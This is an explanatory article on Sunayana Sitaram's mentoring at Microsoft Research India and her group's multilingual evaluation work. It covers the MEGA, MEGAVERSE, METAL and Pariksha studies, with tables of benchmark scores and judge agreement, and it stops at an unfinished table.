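# Sunayana Sitaram's mentorship at Microsoft Research India and its influence on multilingual evaluation

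## The laboratory, its research fellows and the work before 2023

Sunayana Sitaram is a principal researcher at Microsoft Research India, the company's computer-science laboratory in Bengaluru. She studies how well language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work in languages other than English. Her group became known for large comparisons of models across dozens of languages, beginning with MEGA in 2023. Young researchers on short appointments were first authors on much of that work. Two senior colleagues, Kalika Bali and Monojit Choudhury, shared much of the research and mentoring.

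A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models. Most languages have few benchmarks or none, because writing or labelling the examples in each language costs money and requires speakers with the right skills. A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data for training or testing models, though it may have many millions of speakers. Labelled data is text to which a person has added the right answer, such as whether a review is favourable. Code-mixing, also called code-switching, is the use of two or more languages in one conversation or sentence.

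### Sitaram's route to the laboratory

Sitaram came to multilingual evaluation through speech technology. In a Microsoft Research (2024) podcast, she recalled meeting, as an undergraduate, the principal of a school for blind children in Ahmedabad. The principal, who was also blind, had software that could read his letters aloud in English but not in Gujarati, his own language. She made a Gujarati system her student project. She then went to Carnegie Mellon University, where she studied children's reading aloud for her master's and completed a doctorate in 2015 under Alan W Black, a specialist in speech synthesis. According to her Microsoft Research page in early 2026, her thesis was on modelling pronunciation in low-resource languages. She had spent the summer of 2012 as an intern in Bengaluru, working on a speech recogniser for farmers in rural central India. In 2016 she returned as a postdoctoral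 researcher and began working on code-mixing.

### The research fellow programme

A research fellow at the laboratory is a young researcher, usually between a first degree and a doctorate, on a fixed term of one or two years. Applicants need a bachelor's or master's degree, normally in computer science. According to Microsoft Research's *MSR India Research Fellows Program*, designers, linguists and economists are also welcome, but anyone who has started or finished a doctorate is ineligible. Fellows do research and engineering on the laboratory's projects, from working out an idea to building and testing it, and some do fieldwork in villages. Ganesh Ananthanarayanan, one of the earliest fellows, called the position a "pre-doc" in a testimonial for Microsoft Research. Most of the former fellows whose testimonials Microsoft chose to publish there went on to doctorates.

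The programme began when the laboratory opened in 2005. In Microsoft Research's *Helping young students build a career in research* (2020), Vivek Seshadri, then the programme's director, said it had grown from three people in the first year to more than 50, with close to 1,000 applications a year. Someone at the laboratory reads each application and judges whether any project suits the candidate. The staff then rank the pool, and individual researchers pick from it. Fellows therefore arrive assigned to a project and, in practice, to the person who runs it.

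Seshadri thought the length of the appointment mattered most, because a researcher can set a big goal for a fellow who stays a year or two. He doubted that a six-month intern could contribute as much. The division between fellows and interns was less sharp than that, since Ishaan Watts, whom Sitaram lists as an intern, became first author of Pariksha, a large 2024 study of human and machine judges in Indian languages. Seshadri was one of his co-authors.

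Sitaram took over the programme after Seshadri. On the 2024 version of her Microsoft page, *Sunayana Sitaram*, she called herself its director and said her goal was to give the fellows the best possible experience. Her term is usually dated 2022 to 2024, but the evidence is weak, since the dates come from Stackforce's *Sunayana Sitaram*, a recruitment site's copy of her own profile text. A speaker biography from Analytics India Magazine puts the number of fellows under her at around 65. As director, she had a say in how the laboratory treated its fellows, but she did not supervise all of them. Most worked for other people, in fields as far from hers as cryptography and databases.

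### Who supervised whom

Four junior researchers (Kabir Ahuja, Rishav Hada, Varun Gumma and Watts) were first or joint first authors on the group's best-known papers. The evidence on who supervised them is stronger for some than for others.

The clearest case is Ahuja, who named Sitaram and Choudhury as his supervisors in his speaker biography for Microsoft Research's *MEGA* talk while he was still a fellow. He also worked with Navin Goyal on the mathematical properties of transformers, the network design behind current language models.

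In his CV of November 2024, Gumma lists Sitaram as his adviser only for an internship from May to July 2023, and Bali as his adviser for the fellowship that followed. The fellowship was at SCAI, a centre for technology with social impact, and Microsoft Research lists Bali among the centre's people. Yet Sitaram includes him among her research fellows on her 2026 page, though not on the 2024 version. Both accounts can be true, because the mentoring was shared, with Bali as the formal adviser. Of the ten papers on the CV that he wrote with either woman, Sitaram is last author of seven and Bali of three, and in computer science the last place usually goes to the senior researcher. One of the seven credits Sitaram and Mohit Jain, another researcher at the laboratory, with equal mentorship.

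For Watts the evidence is Sitaram's list, where he appears as an intern in both versions, and her place as last author of Pariksha.

There seems to be no public record of who supervised Hada. He was a research fellow and wrote many papers with Sitaram, but he is on neither version of her list. He names no supervisor in his profiles on GitHub, at Underline (*Rishav Hada*) and at Future AGI, a later employer (*Rishav Hada*). Sitaram's ACL Anthology page, *Sunayana Sitaram*, shows her as last author of two papers on language models as judges that he led or co-led. Bali is last author of his prize-winning study of gender bias in Hindi language technology, and of a paper on a speech synthesiser for Mundari on which he was second author. Sitaram and Bali may have supervised him jointly, or Bali may have supervised him while Sitaram was a close collaborator. Hada's absence from Sitaram's list makes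 the second explanation slightly more likely.

### Project Melange and GLUECoS

The laboratory regularly let junior researchers take the lead before Sitaram joined. Bali and Choudhury were working on Project Melange, a study of code-mixing that began in 2014. Shruti Rijhwani, a fellow in 2015 and 2016, joined this work with Choudhury as her mentor and Bali as a close colleague. She became first author of a 2017 paper on detecting code-mixing on Twitter.

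Melange had little mixed-language text for training models, because people mix languages mostly in speech and informal chat. The team decided to generate some. Choudhury explained the idea to Shah in *Model Behaviour*, a 2022 feature made in partnership with Microsoft India. Mixed speech has rules, so a Hindi speaker may say "I am going kal" (*kal* is "tomorrow") but not "I am kal going". The researchers wrote an algorithm that took a Hindi sentence and its English translation and produced only the mixtures that linguistic theory allows, then trained models on the output. Sitaram joined the work after she arrived, and all three senior researchers co-wrote a 2018 paper on the method, with Adithya Pratapa as first author.

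That same year Google released BERT, a language model whose multilingual version, mBERT, was trained on text in 104 languages. Choudhury's team found that it handled mixed text well without special training. Choudhury told Shah that the linguistic theory behind the artificial data was "still beautiful but not useful".

GLUECoS, the group's benchmark for code-mixed text, gives a less gloomy answer. Khanuja, Dandapat and colleagues (2020), in *GLUECoS*, with Sitaram and Choudhury among the authors, assembled 11 datasets in two language pairs, English–Hindi and English–Spanish. Simran Khanuja, the first author, is on Sitaram's list of former interns and fellows. The benchmark has six tasks:

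- language identification: labelling each word with its language
- part-of-speech tagging: marking nouns, verbs and so on
- named entity recognition: finding the names of people, places and organisations
- sentiment analysis: judging a text positive, negative or neutral
- question answering
- natural language inference: deciding whether a statement follows from a given text or contradicts it

Only English–Hindi has the last two. The inference task was new, and its texts are conversations from Bollywood films.

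Khanuja and colleagues compared older methods, which represent each word by a list of numbers shared across two languages, with mBERT and a modified mBERT. They made the modified version by training mBERT further on millions of artificial mixed sentences of the Melange kind, then on 93,000 real ones. Plain mBERT beat the older methods on every dataset where they tried both. On one English–Hindi tagging set it scored 87, against 78 for the best older method. The modified version beat plain mBERT on nine of the 11 datasets, by between a fraction of a point and just over three points. The artificial data may therefore still have helped after BERT, but not much, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the real sentences because the modified model was trained on both.

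Some of the test sets are also very small. The modified model lost four points on question answering, which has 63 test questions, and gained two on inference, which has 130 test examples, so neither difference should carry much weight. The absolute scores are more informative. The score for language identification was about 96, but the best model on inference was right 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The paper concluded that the problem was far from solved outside language identification.

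Sitaram calls GLUECoS the first benchmark for code-mixing, but *A Survey of Code-switching* (2023) gives that credit jointly to GLUECoS and LinCE, which came out the same year as GLUECoS and has more language pairs but fewer tasks. According to the survey, both benchmarks are limited because much of their material is annotated tweets, a single kind of code-mixing, and they cover few language pairs.

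### Six classes of languages

GLUECoS dealt with a gap in two well-studied language pairs. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) tried to measure the gap across the world's languages in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World*. NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with human language. Pratik Joshi, Sebastin Santy and Amar Budhiraja contributed equally as first authors, and Bali and Choudhury were the senior authors. Sitaram is not an author, but in 2024 she described it as a paper from "our lab" and as the starting point for her own questions about language models.

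Joshi and colleagues plotted each language by the number of labelled datasets it had in two large catalogues and the amount of unlabelled text it had, for which they used Wikipedia pages. They ignored the size of the labelled datasets because a translation system needs millions of examples, while a question-answering system may need only 100,000. The languages fell into six groups.

| Class | Nickname | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
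|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Bhojpuri, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 0.3 billion |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Seven languages had ample labelled and unlabelled data, while 88% of those in the study had almost none of either. A class 3 language has plenty of web text but few labelled datasets, so a model like mBERT can learn it, but researchers struggle to test the result. Class 0 languages have hardly any text to learn from, and the team feared that the new models would only widen the gap.

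They also found that the well-supplied languages do not cover the grammatical variety of the rest. Of the 1,139 values that grammatical features can take in a standard database, 549 occur only in languages in classes 0 to 2. Amharic has nine such features, while its relative Arabic has none. In an earlier test of matching English sentences with sentences in other languages, the error rate was 61% for Amharic and 8% for Arabic. The comparison is suggestive at most, because Arabic also has far more data. The classes caught on, and *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) still cites the paper.

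### LITMUS: predicting scores without a test

By 2021 mBERT and its successor XLM-R could in principle serve about 100 languages, but a typical benchmark covered between four and 15. Writing tests for the rest would take years. The LITMUS project, in which Sitaram, Bali and Choudhury all took part, tried to estimate models' scores in untested languages from their scores in tested ones. *Predicting the Performance of Multilingual NLP Models* (Srinivasan, Sitaram and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. Its first author, Anirudh Srinivasan, is also on Sitaram's list.

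The method depends on these models' ability, after further training on labelled examples of a task in one language (the pivot), to often do the same task in other languages (the targets). The researchers began by collecting scores for every pairing of pivot and target that existing data allowed. XNLI, an inference benchmark in 15 languages, gave 15 × 15 = 225 scores.

Next they described each pairing with four numbers:

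- **Data size.** The logarithm of the amount of text in the target language that the model saw in its original training.
- **Familiar grammar.** They ranked 541 grammatical features by how much training text exhibits them, then took the average of 1/rank over the features the target language has. A language full of rare features gets a low value. Yoruba, for instance, counts in twenties, which few of mBERT's languages do.
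- **Shared vocabulary.** The word pieces that pivot and target have in common, divided by all the pieces that occur in either.
- **Distance.** How far apart the two languages are in a database of linguistic properties such as syntax.

XGBoost, a standard statistical learning method, then fitted a model relating these four numbers to the known scores. The model predicts the score for a new pairing from that pairing's four numbers.

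Srinivasan and colleagues tested the predictor in two ways. They first hid a single score and predicted it from all the others, including other scores for the same target language. Then they hid every score for a target language, as if it had no test set. In this harder test, the predictions were off by about two percentage points on XNLI and by 10 to 15 on part-of-speech tagging and named entity recognition. The XNLI result makes the method look better than it is, because scores there vary so little between languages that guessing the average also came close. In the first test, the errors were often about half as large.

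The method therefore works well for filling gaps in a partly full table. It is much weaker for a language that nobody has tested, which is the case that matters most for low-resource languages, and an error of 15 points can be the difference between a usable system and a useless one. The paper acknowledged that the method might need more work for untested languages.

The group released the code as LITMUS Predictor, and Ahuja extended the argument with Sandipan Dandapat, Sitaram and Choudhury in *Beyond Static Models and Test Sets* (2022). They pointed out that most tasks had test sets in fewer than 20 languages, and reported that predicting a model's performance worked about as well as testing it on a machine-translated English test, without the cost of translation. That is a modest standard, since a translated test only estimates how a model handles text that speakers of the language would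 write. Others are still working on the problem, and *Litmus (Re)Agent* (2026) offers a benchmark for such predictions and a system of AI agents that makes them.

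## 2023: MEGA and the gap between English and other languages

Sitaram's group started MEGA, short for Multilingual Evaluation of Generative AI, when ChatGPT came out. In the 2024 Microsoft Research podcast, Sitaram said they wanted to know how far such models fell behind in languages other than English, and whether they were better or worse in those languages than the older, specialised models. After LITMUS, which had estimated scores for languages without tests, the group returned to measuring scores in MEGA, using tests that other researchers had already published.

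Microsoft Research's *MEGA* paper first appeared in March 2023, covering eight tasks and 33 languages and testing one OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The final version, published that December at EMNLP, a large NLP conference, covered 16 datasets and 70 languages and added GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Kabir Ahuja was first author and Sitaram last. Slides from a Microsoft Research seminar in June 2023 list Sitaram as project lead, with Ahuja and Millicent Ochieng, of the company's research institute in Africa, as presenters. Newer models replaced the three tested models long ago, so the scores below are historical.

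### Building a prompt

Researchers fine-tune an older model such as mBERT for each task, which means training it further on labelled examples. A generative model such as GPT-4 can attempt a task from its prompt alone. A MEGA prompt has five ingredients:

1. an instruction, I, that describes the task
2. *k* worked examples, each an input *x* with its right answer *y*
3. the test item, which has no answer
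4. a template, T, that turns an entry in the dataset into readable text
5. a verbalizer, V, that turns the dataset's label into an ordinary word

The prompt joins them end to end:

I + T(*x*₁) + V(*y*₁) + … + T(*xₖ*) + V(*yₖ*) + T(*x*_test)

In the inference benchmark XNLI, for example, the instruction describes the task as deciding whether one text follows from another. The template presents both texts with the choice "True, False, or Neither?", and the verbalizer turns the label "entailment" into "True". The model gets eight such cases with answers and a ninth without. It can reply with any text, but only an exact match with the expected word counts as correct. For question answering and summarisation, where the texts are longer, the team used four worked examples.

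The instruction and template stayed in English throughout. The team varied the language of the rest, here for a test in Hindi:

| Strategy | Worked examples | Test item |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | Hindi | Hindi |
| Zero-shot cross-lingual | English | Hindi |
| Translate-test | English | Hindi, put into English by Bing Translator |

The language of the prompt examples mattered most for languages with very little text. When the examples were in English, GPT-3.5-Turbo often responded to items in Quechua or Haitian Creole by saying it did not understand the language. It almost never did this when the examples were in the same language as the item. To save money, the team ran GPT-4 with monolingual prompts on most datasets and tried translate-test on only two.

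### GPT-4 against an older model

The main rival was TULRv6, a fine-tuned multilingual model that then led a standard multilingual benchmark. These are average scores across languages, out of 100:

| Dataset | Task | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | TULRv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | inference | 62.1 | 75.4 | 88.8 |
| PAWS-X | recognising paraphrases | 70.0 | 73.0 | 93.2 |
| XCOPA | cause and effect | 79.1 | 89.7 | 82.2 |
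| XQuAD | question answering | 60.4 | 68.3 | 86.0 |
| PAN-X | named entities | 40.3 | 55.5 | 84.7 |

GPT-4 beat TULRv6 only on XCOPA, a test of common sense. The comparison was uneven, because TULRv6 had learned each task from a full set of English training examples, while GPT-4 had seen only a handful. But anyone building a Hindi or Swahili product in 2023 had to choose between these two options, and the older model was better for many tasks.

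The average scores don't show the gap between languages. On XNLI, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 76.2% in English and 49.1% in Urdu, where guessing would give about 33%. GPT-4 scored 84.9% in English and 68.1% in Urdu, and TULRv6 scored 93.3% and 82.7%. GPT-4's gap was therefore smaller than GPT-3.5-Turbo's but still larger than that of the older TULRv6.

Sitaram's explanation in the podcast was that English performance had in some cases shot up and left other languages behind. That is hard to reconcile with the detailed scores in Microsoft Research's *MEGA* paper. The paper gives English results for both GPT-4 and TULRv6 on five datasets, and TULRv6 scores higher on all of them. On XNLI, at least, GPT-4's gap was wider because its score dropped further outside English.

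Translating the question into English helped most in the languages where the model was weakest. GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores in Burmese, Tamil and Telugu rose by more than 30% in relative terms, while its scores in French and Spanish hardly changed. On XStoryCloze, where the model picks the right ending for a four-sentence story, translate-test raised GPT-4's accuracy in Burmese from 77.6% to 93.2% but lowered it in Swahili from 98.4% to 93.6%. When a model already performs well enough in a language, translation errors lower its accuracy more than translation raises it.

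Translation did not bring scores in the weaker languages up to the English level either. It raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on Urdu XNLI from 49.1% to 54%, still 22 points below English. The March version of MEGA also warned that translation can lose local meaning, and that developers who rely on it would have to rethink their safety filters.

### Tokenizer fertility and training text

A tokenizer cuts text into pieces called tokens before a language model processes it. Tokenizer fertility is the average number of tokens per word. According to Microsoft Research's *MEGA* paper, OpenAI's tokenizers produced about ten tokens per word for Tamil and Malayalam. At that level, they were cutting words almost into single bytes.

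Text-davinci-003 could take in 4,096 tokens at a time. That is about 4,100 words at one token per word, which is fairly close to the rate for English, but only about 410 words at ten tokens per word. A question-answering prompt with four worked examples and a test item contains five passages with their questions, so at the higher rate there is room for about 80 words each. OpenAI also charged by the token, so a Tamil text could cost nearly ten times as much as an English one with the same number of words. The difference is smaller for the same content, since one Tamil word often expresses what takes several words in English.

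Because of this limit, the team cut each passage into chunks and gave text-davinci-003 only the chunk that a search tool judged closest to the question. That chunk contained the answer 86% of the time in English but only 6% of the time in Telugu. Text-davinci-003 scored 5.8 out of 100 on Telugu questions in the TyDiQA dataset, while GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had room for the whole passage, scored 70.9. The low score is mostly a result of the failed search, so it is a poor measure of the model's ability in Telugu.

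On six tasks, languages with higher tokenizer fertility tended to have lower scores. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the correlations ranged from −0.75 to −0.98, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. On several other tasks, the correlation was weak or absent.

The amount of training text also seemed to matter. OpenAI had not published the figures for its newer models, so the team used those for GPT-3, whose training text was about 93% English. French and Japanese had similar fertility, but GPT-3's training text included roughly 3.5 billion tokens of French and 214 million of Japanese. On PAWS-X, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 72.1% in French and 67.2% in Japanese. This is only one pair of languages, and they also differ in script and grammar. The effects of fertility and training text are also hard to separate, because tokenizers usually handle languages with little text poorly. The team presented these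 results only as correlations.

### Prompts tuned in English

The wording of a prompt can change a score considerably. For each dataset, the team tried several English templates on English questions, kept the best, and used it for every language. This choice could have put the other languages at a disadvantage.

They checked this on four languages. For Urdu and Swahili on XNLI, a separate search through ten templates led to the same choice as for English. For Haitian Creole on XCOPA, a different template raised accuracy from 72% to 75.6%, while for Tamil the newly chosen template did slightly worse. The team suspected that 100 Tamil questions were too few for choosing a template. Four languages out of 70 is a small sample, but gains of this size would not close a 27-point gap.

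The team also tried templates in the language of the test, and scores fell. On IndicXNLI, a version of XNLI in 11 Indian languages, text-davinci-003's score dropped from 49.6% to 38.7%. The team had translated these templates with Bing and found that the translations often made little sense. One Marathi template for a related test swapped the two texts the model was supposed to compare. The experiment shows that bad translations lower scores, but not how well templates written by native speakers would work.

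### Translated tests

XNLI, PAWS-X, XCOPA, XStoryCloze, MLQA and XQuAD all consist largely of translations from English. IndicXNLI was translated by machine, and native speakers checked the result. Translation gives every language the same questions, which makes the scores directly comparable. But the questions come from life in English-speaking countries, so a model could do well on them in Tamil and still answer few questions about Tamil Nadu correctly.

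In the March version of MEGA, the team acknowledged that translated tests lose local and cultural context. They defended benchmarks as a starting point but also called for evaluation by people, which the group took up in Pariksha with newly written questions. It is unclear whether the translations widen or narrow the measured gap between English and other languages. Missing local content probably makes the models look better than they are, while clumsy translations make questions harder in every language but English.

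### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions in a model's training data, which inflates its score because the model may remember the answers. In one fairly clear case in MEGA, the open multilingual model BLOOMZ beat GPT-4 on XQuAD by 70.7 to 68.3. BLOOMZ's developers had fine-tuned it on XQuAD, probably including the questions that MEGA used.

The team had no access to GPT-4's training data, so they tested for contamination by asking the model to describe each dataset's languages, structure and purpose from memory. They also checked whether anyone could read the test questions online without downloading them, and whether the dataset was older than September 2021, the cut-off date they used for the training data. GPT-4 fully described eight of the 15 datasets they checked, partially described four and failed on three, including both code-mixed sets. The team concluded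 that most of the datasets were very likely contaminated.

This is weak evidence about any particular question, since a model can describe a dataset without having seen its contents. GPT-4 described IndicXNLI in full, although the dataset came out in April 2022, after the cut-off. It may have inferred the description from the name.

MEGA argued that the models still did badly in low-resource languages despite any contamination, so the true gap might be even larger. This doesn't follow, because if a model has memorised more of the English questions than of the others, its English score is more inflated and the true gap is smaller. The argument works much better for the comparison with TULRv6, because contamination would have helped GPT-4 and it still lost on most datasets. XStoryCloze also supports the case for a gap, since contamination was less strongly suspected there and GPT-4 with monolingual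 prompts still scored 99.6% in English and 77.6% in Burmese.

### MEGAVERSE

By the time the group finished MEGA, other companies had released many more models. *MEGAVERSE* (Ahuja, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to 22 datasets and 83 languages. Sanchit Ahuja was first author this time and Sitaram was again last, with Gumma, Watts and Hada among the others. The new datasets included questions in African languages, translation into and out of Indian languages, and two tests with images. The paper also added Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro and several smaller models with publicly downloadable weights, such as Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma.

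The smaller models did much worse outside English. On XQuAD, GPT-4 scored 83.2 in English and 63.9 in Hindi, while the 7-billion-parameter Gemma fell from 73.3 to 41.4. In translation from English into Odia, GPT-4 scored 33.4 on a measure of overlap with a human translation, compared with 1.6 for Gemma and 0.7 for the largest Llama 2. IndicTrans2, a specialised translation system, scored 40.2. On AfriQA, a set of questions in ten African languages with no passage to read, GPT-4 averaged 27.9 and none of the open models reached 3. Sitaram said in the podcast that start-ups choosing a small model because it is cheap may not get the same quality in other languages.

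Some of the Llama scores look too low to be explained by language. On XQuAD, the largest Llama 2 model scored 19.8 even in English and gave almost no exact answers in any language, probably because it was answering in the wrong format.

Sanchit Ahuja and colleagues also replaced the dataset descriptions with two better tests of contamination. For GPT-4 and PaLM 2, they had each model write three reworded versions of a test question, then showed it all three with the original and asked which it preferred. A model that has never seen the question should pick the original about a quarter of the time. They scaled the excess so that 0 is chance and 1 means the model always picks the original, and corrected for models that favour one position in a list. Four of the five datasets were highly contaminated, and GPT-4 showed more contamination than PaLM 2.

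For GPT-4 on XNLI, the value was 0.45 in both English and Urdu and 0.08 in Chinese. If these values are reliable, memorised questions do not explain the gap between English and Urdu. But a model that writes poor Urdu will produce poor rewordings, which make the original easy to spot. The paper acknowledged this weakness.

The second test needs access to the probabilities a model assigns to text, so it works only for open models. The order of questions in a dataset is arbitrary, so if a model assigns a clearly higher probability to the published order than to shuffled ones, the file was very likely in its training data. The group ran this test on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma with six datasets. It indicated contamination with PAWS-X, XCOPA and a dialogue dataset in all three models, and with XQuAD in Llama 2 and Mistral. The paper's text also lists Gemma as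 contaminated with XQuAD, but Gemma's result does not meet the paper's own threshold for contamination. XNLI and XStoryCloze showed no significant sign of contamination in any of the three models.

These tests can detect a problem but cannot correct a score for it. The group did have one encouraging result on a dataset that GPT-4 had failed to describe, the English–Hindi inference test from GLUECoS. GPT-4 scored 90.4% on it, compared with 63% for the best model of 2020.

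### The gap in 2026

The gap has shrunk a great deal in the best proprietary models, but it persists, and in open models it is often still large. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asia, Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 99.2 in English and 96.4 in low-resource languages on mathematics. On XQuAD, one of MEGA's datasets, it scored 87.9 and 81.7. Open models did far worse than Gemini in the low-resource languages. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.2 in English and 54.6 in Thai on XQuAD. The languages differ, so the comparison with Gemini is rough, and XQuAD has been online since 2019.

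Translation has improved similarly. According to *M-GATE* (2026), average scores for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive releases, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. The average for high-resource languages is 0.85.

The gap MEGAVERSE found between proprietary and open models remains. *HealMed* (2026) reports results for 14 models on medical questions in nine languages. In Thai, Swahili and Zulu, the proprietary models averaged between 79% and 84%, and no open or specialised medical model averaged above 60%. Most of the drop in accuracy was in Swahili and Zulu, while scores in Thai were about the same as in Japanese and Chinese. Open models also lack basic knowledge of many languages. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 was right almost 99% of the time in the languages with the most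 data. In languages with little or no data, every model tested scored between 60% and 69%, where guessing would score 50%.

Multi-step tasks are a newer concern. *LoWAgent* (2026) tests AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. The agents did worse in five low-resource languages than in English, even when they ran on GPT-6 or Gemini, and performance again dropped the most with open models. Anthropic began publishing its own figures for the gap between English and low-resource languages in the 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

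In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, Rafael da Silva and Jeff Eicher (2026) tested models' understanding of the same articles in 18 languages. They chose 16 of them to range from languages with plenty of online text to those with almost none, mostly using the six resource classes of 2020. On average, comprehension in these 16 was 0.077 lower than in English but only 0.016 lower than in Portuguese. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from switching from English to any other language, even one with plenty of text. This complicates the usual picture, in which scores fall as a language's resources do.

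## 2023 to 2025: people and language models as judges of answers in many languages

Most of MEGA's tests came with an answer key, so a program could mark them. Much of what people ask a chatbot has no key, because many different replies to a question about back pain, or many summaries of the same article, could be good. Older automatic measures count the words that a reply shares with a reference answer, so a good reply that uses other words gets a low score. Native speakers can judge such replies properly, but they are expensive, slow, and hard to find for some languages. In 2023 Sitaram's group began to study whether a language model could judge the replies instead.

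An LLM judge is a large language model that follows written instructions to score or compare other models' answers. In direct assessment, the judge scores a single answer on a scale. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers to the same question and chooses the better one. People can do both tasks, so researchers can check the LLM's judgments against theirs.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose a person and an LLM judge each sort 100 answers into good and bad, and they agree on 70. If each calls half the answers good, they would agree on about 50 by chance. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, corrects for this:

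kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa can also mislead, because a low value may just mean that nearly all the answers were good. If both judges call 95% of the answers good, they will agree on 90.5% by chance, so an observed agreement of 92% gives a kappa of only 0.16.

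### GPT-4's generous scores

Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, checked GPT-4's scores for texts from a writing application against those of native speakers. The paper was published in the Findings of EACL, a European NLP conference, in 2024. The application could draft a document from a short prompt, continue a text, or summarise one. Three people scored each of 7,373 texts, giving about 22,000 sets of human scores. The abstract gives the number of languages as eight, but the paper lists nine, including English. None was low-resource, and those with the fewest resources (Czech, Italian and Brazilian Portuguese) were in the second-highest of six resource classes.

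People and GPT-4 scored each text from 0 to 2 on how natural it sounded to a native speaker, its general quality and how well it did the task. They also marked whether it contained offensive or invented content.

GPT-4 and the human annotators both gave a 2 in most cases, but GPT-4 kept giving 2s when the annotators disagreed with each other or gave lower scores. In Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese, the annotators disagreed on about a quarter of the texts, and GPT-4 almost never gave those texts a 0 or 1. On a measure from 0 to 1, agreement between GPT-4 and the annotators was 0.97 in English and 0.78 in Japanese, while agreement among the annotators was 0.98 in English and 0.91 in Japanese.

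The team also shuffled a tenth of the words in some texts to see whether the score for natural language would drop. It never did for texts written in Chinese or Japanese. The team suggests flexible word order as one possible reason, but this is hard to accept for Chinese, where much of the grammar depends on word order.

Because most of the texts were good, a judge that always gave 2 would also have agreed with people much of the time. The application ran on GPT-4, so GPT-4 was scoring its own output, and a bias toward its own style may partly explain its overly high scores. Hada and colleagues advised developers to check any LLM judge against native speakers' judgments in each language before using it.

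### METAL: summaries made to vary in quality

For their next study, *METAL*, Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2024) built a more varied set of texts. Hada and Varun Gumma shared first authorship of the paper, which appeared in the Findings of NAACL, the North American NLP conference. The team took 100 articles in each of ten languages, including English, Chinese, Bengali and Swahili. GPT-4 wrote one good and one deliberately bad summary of each article, and the team kept one of the two at random. Three native speakers then scored each of the 1,000 summaries on the same five measures as before.

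GPT-4 was poor at writing deliberately bad summaries. Native speakers gave full marks for natural language to 65% of the good summaries and 62% of the bad ones. The difference was larger for how well the summaries did their task, where 55% of the good ones and 43% of the bad ones got full marks. The set still had far more low scores than the earlier set.

The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Google's PaLM 2 as judges, each with a short description of the measure and with a detailed one. These are the results for natural language in six of the languages, on a scale from 0 to 1 that does not correct for chance:

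| Language | People with each other | GPT-4, short | GPT-4, detailed | GPT-3.5-Turbo, short | GPT-3.5-Turbo, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Chinese | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Turkish | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Swahili | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Japanese | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Bengali | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

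Detailed instructions helped GPT-4 a little and made little difference to PaLM 2. They made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse in most languages but hardly affected it in English, so a developer who tuned the instructions only in English would have missed the problem. A language's resources also did not predict well how closely the models' judgments matched people's. GPT-4 matched people's judgments much more closely in Swahili than in Japanese.

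The models also had to give reasons for their scores, and these were often poor. PaLM 2 marked down a Chinese summary for adding nothing to the article, although a summary should not add anything. The human annotators also made mistakes. One Hindi summary reported that a president had praised an incident he had condemned. All three annotators gave it full marks for doing its task, even though one pointed out the error and another called the summary very bad. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 both gave it 0.

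### Pariksha

The group moved from summaries to questions about life in India with *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at EMNLP. The study gathered 90,000 human and 30,000 automated evaluations of models in ten Indian languages. It covered 30 models according to the paper and 29 according to Sitaram's Microsoft page. The human judges worked for Karya, an Indian data company that recruits mainly in rural and marginalised communities. Most of the judges who gave feedback had never dealt with chatbot answers before.

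Native speakers at Microsoft and Karya wrote 20 questions for each language: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. One Kannada question asked why film actors rise in politics in neighbouring states but not in Karnataka. Writing the questions separately in each language avoided the main weakness of MEGA's translated tests.

The team used so few questions because it compared every pair of models on each one. In Hindi, 20 models made 190 pairs, which came to 3,800 comparisons across 20 questions. The team repeated 380 comparisons with the two answers in reverse order to see whether position affected the choice. It rarely did, for people or for GPT-4. Three workers judged each comparison on their phones, and GPT-4 judged it once.

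The results went into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will win:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. Chess ratings change after each game, so they depend on the order of play. The team avoided this by fitting all ratings to all results at once. GPT-4o ranked first in most languages, followed by Llama-3 70B. Models that Indian developers had fine-tuned for Indian languages mostly ranked in the middle, above the small open models they were based on.

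Workers and GPT-4 also scored each answer on its own, for natural language, task quality and invented content. The kappas for the two methods were quite different:

| Method and questions | People with each other | People with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
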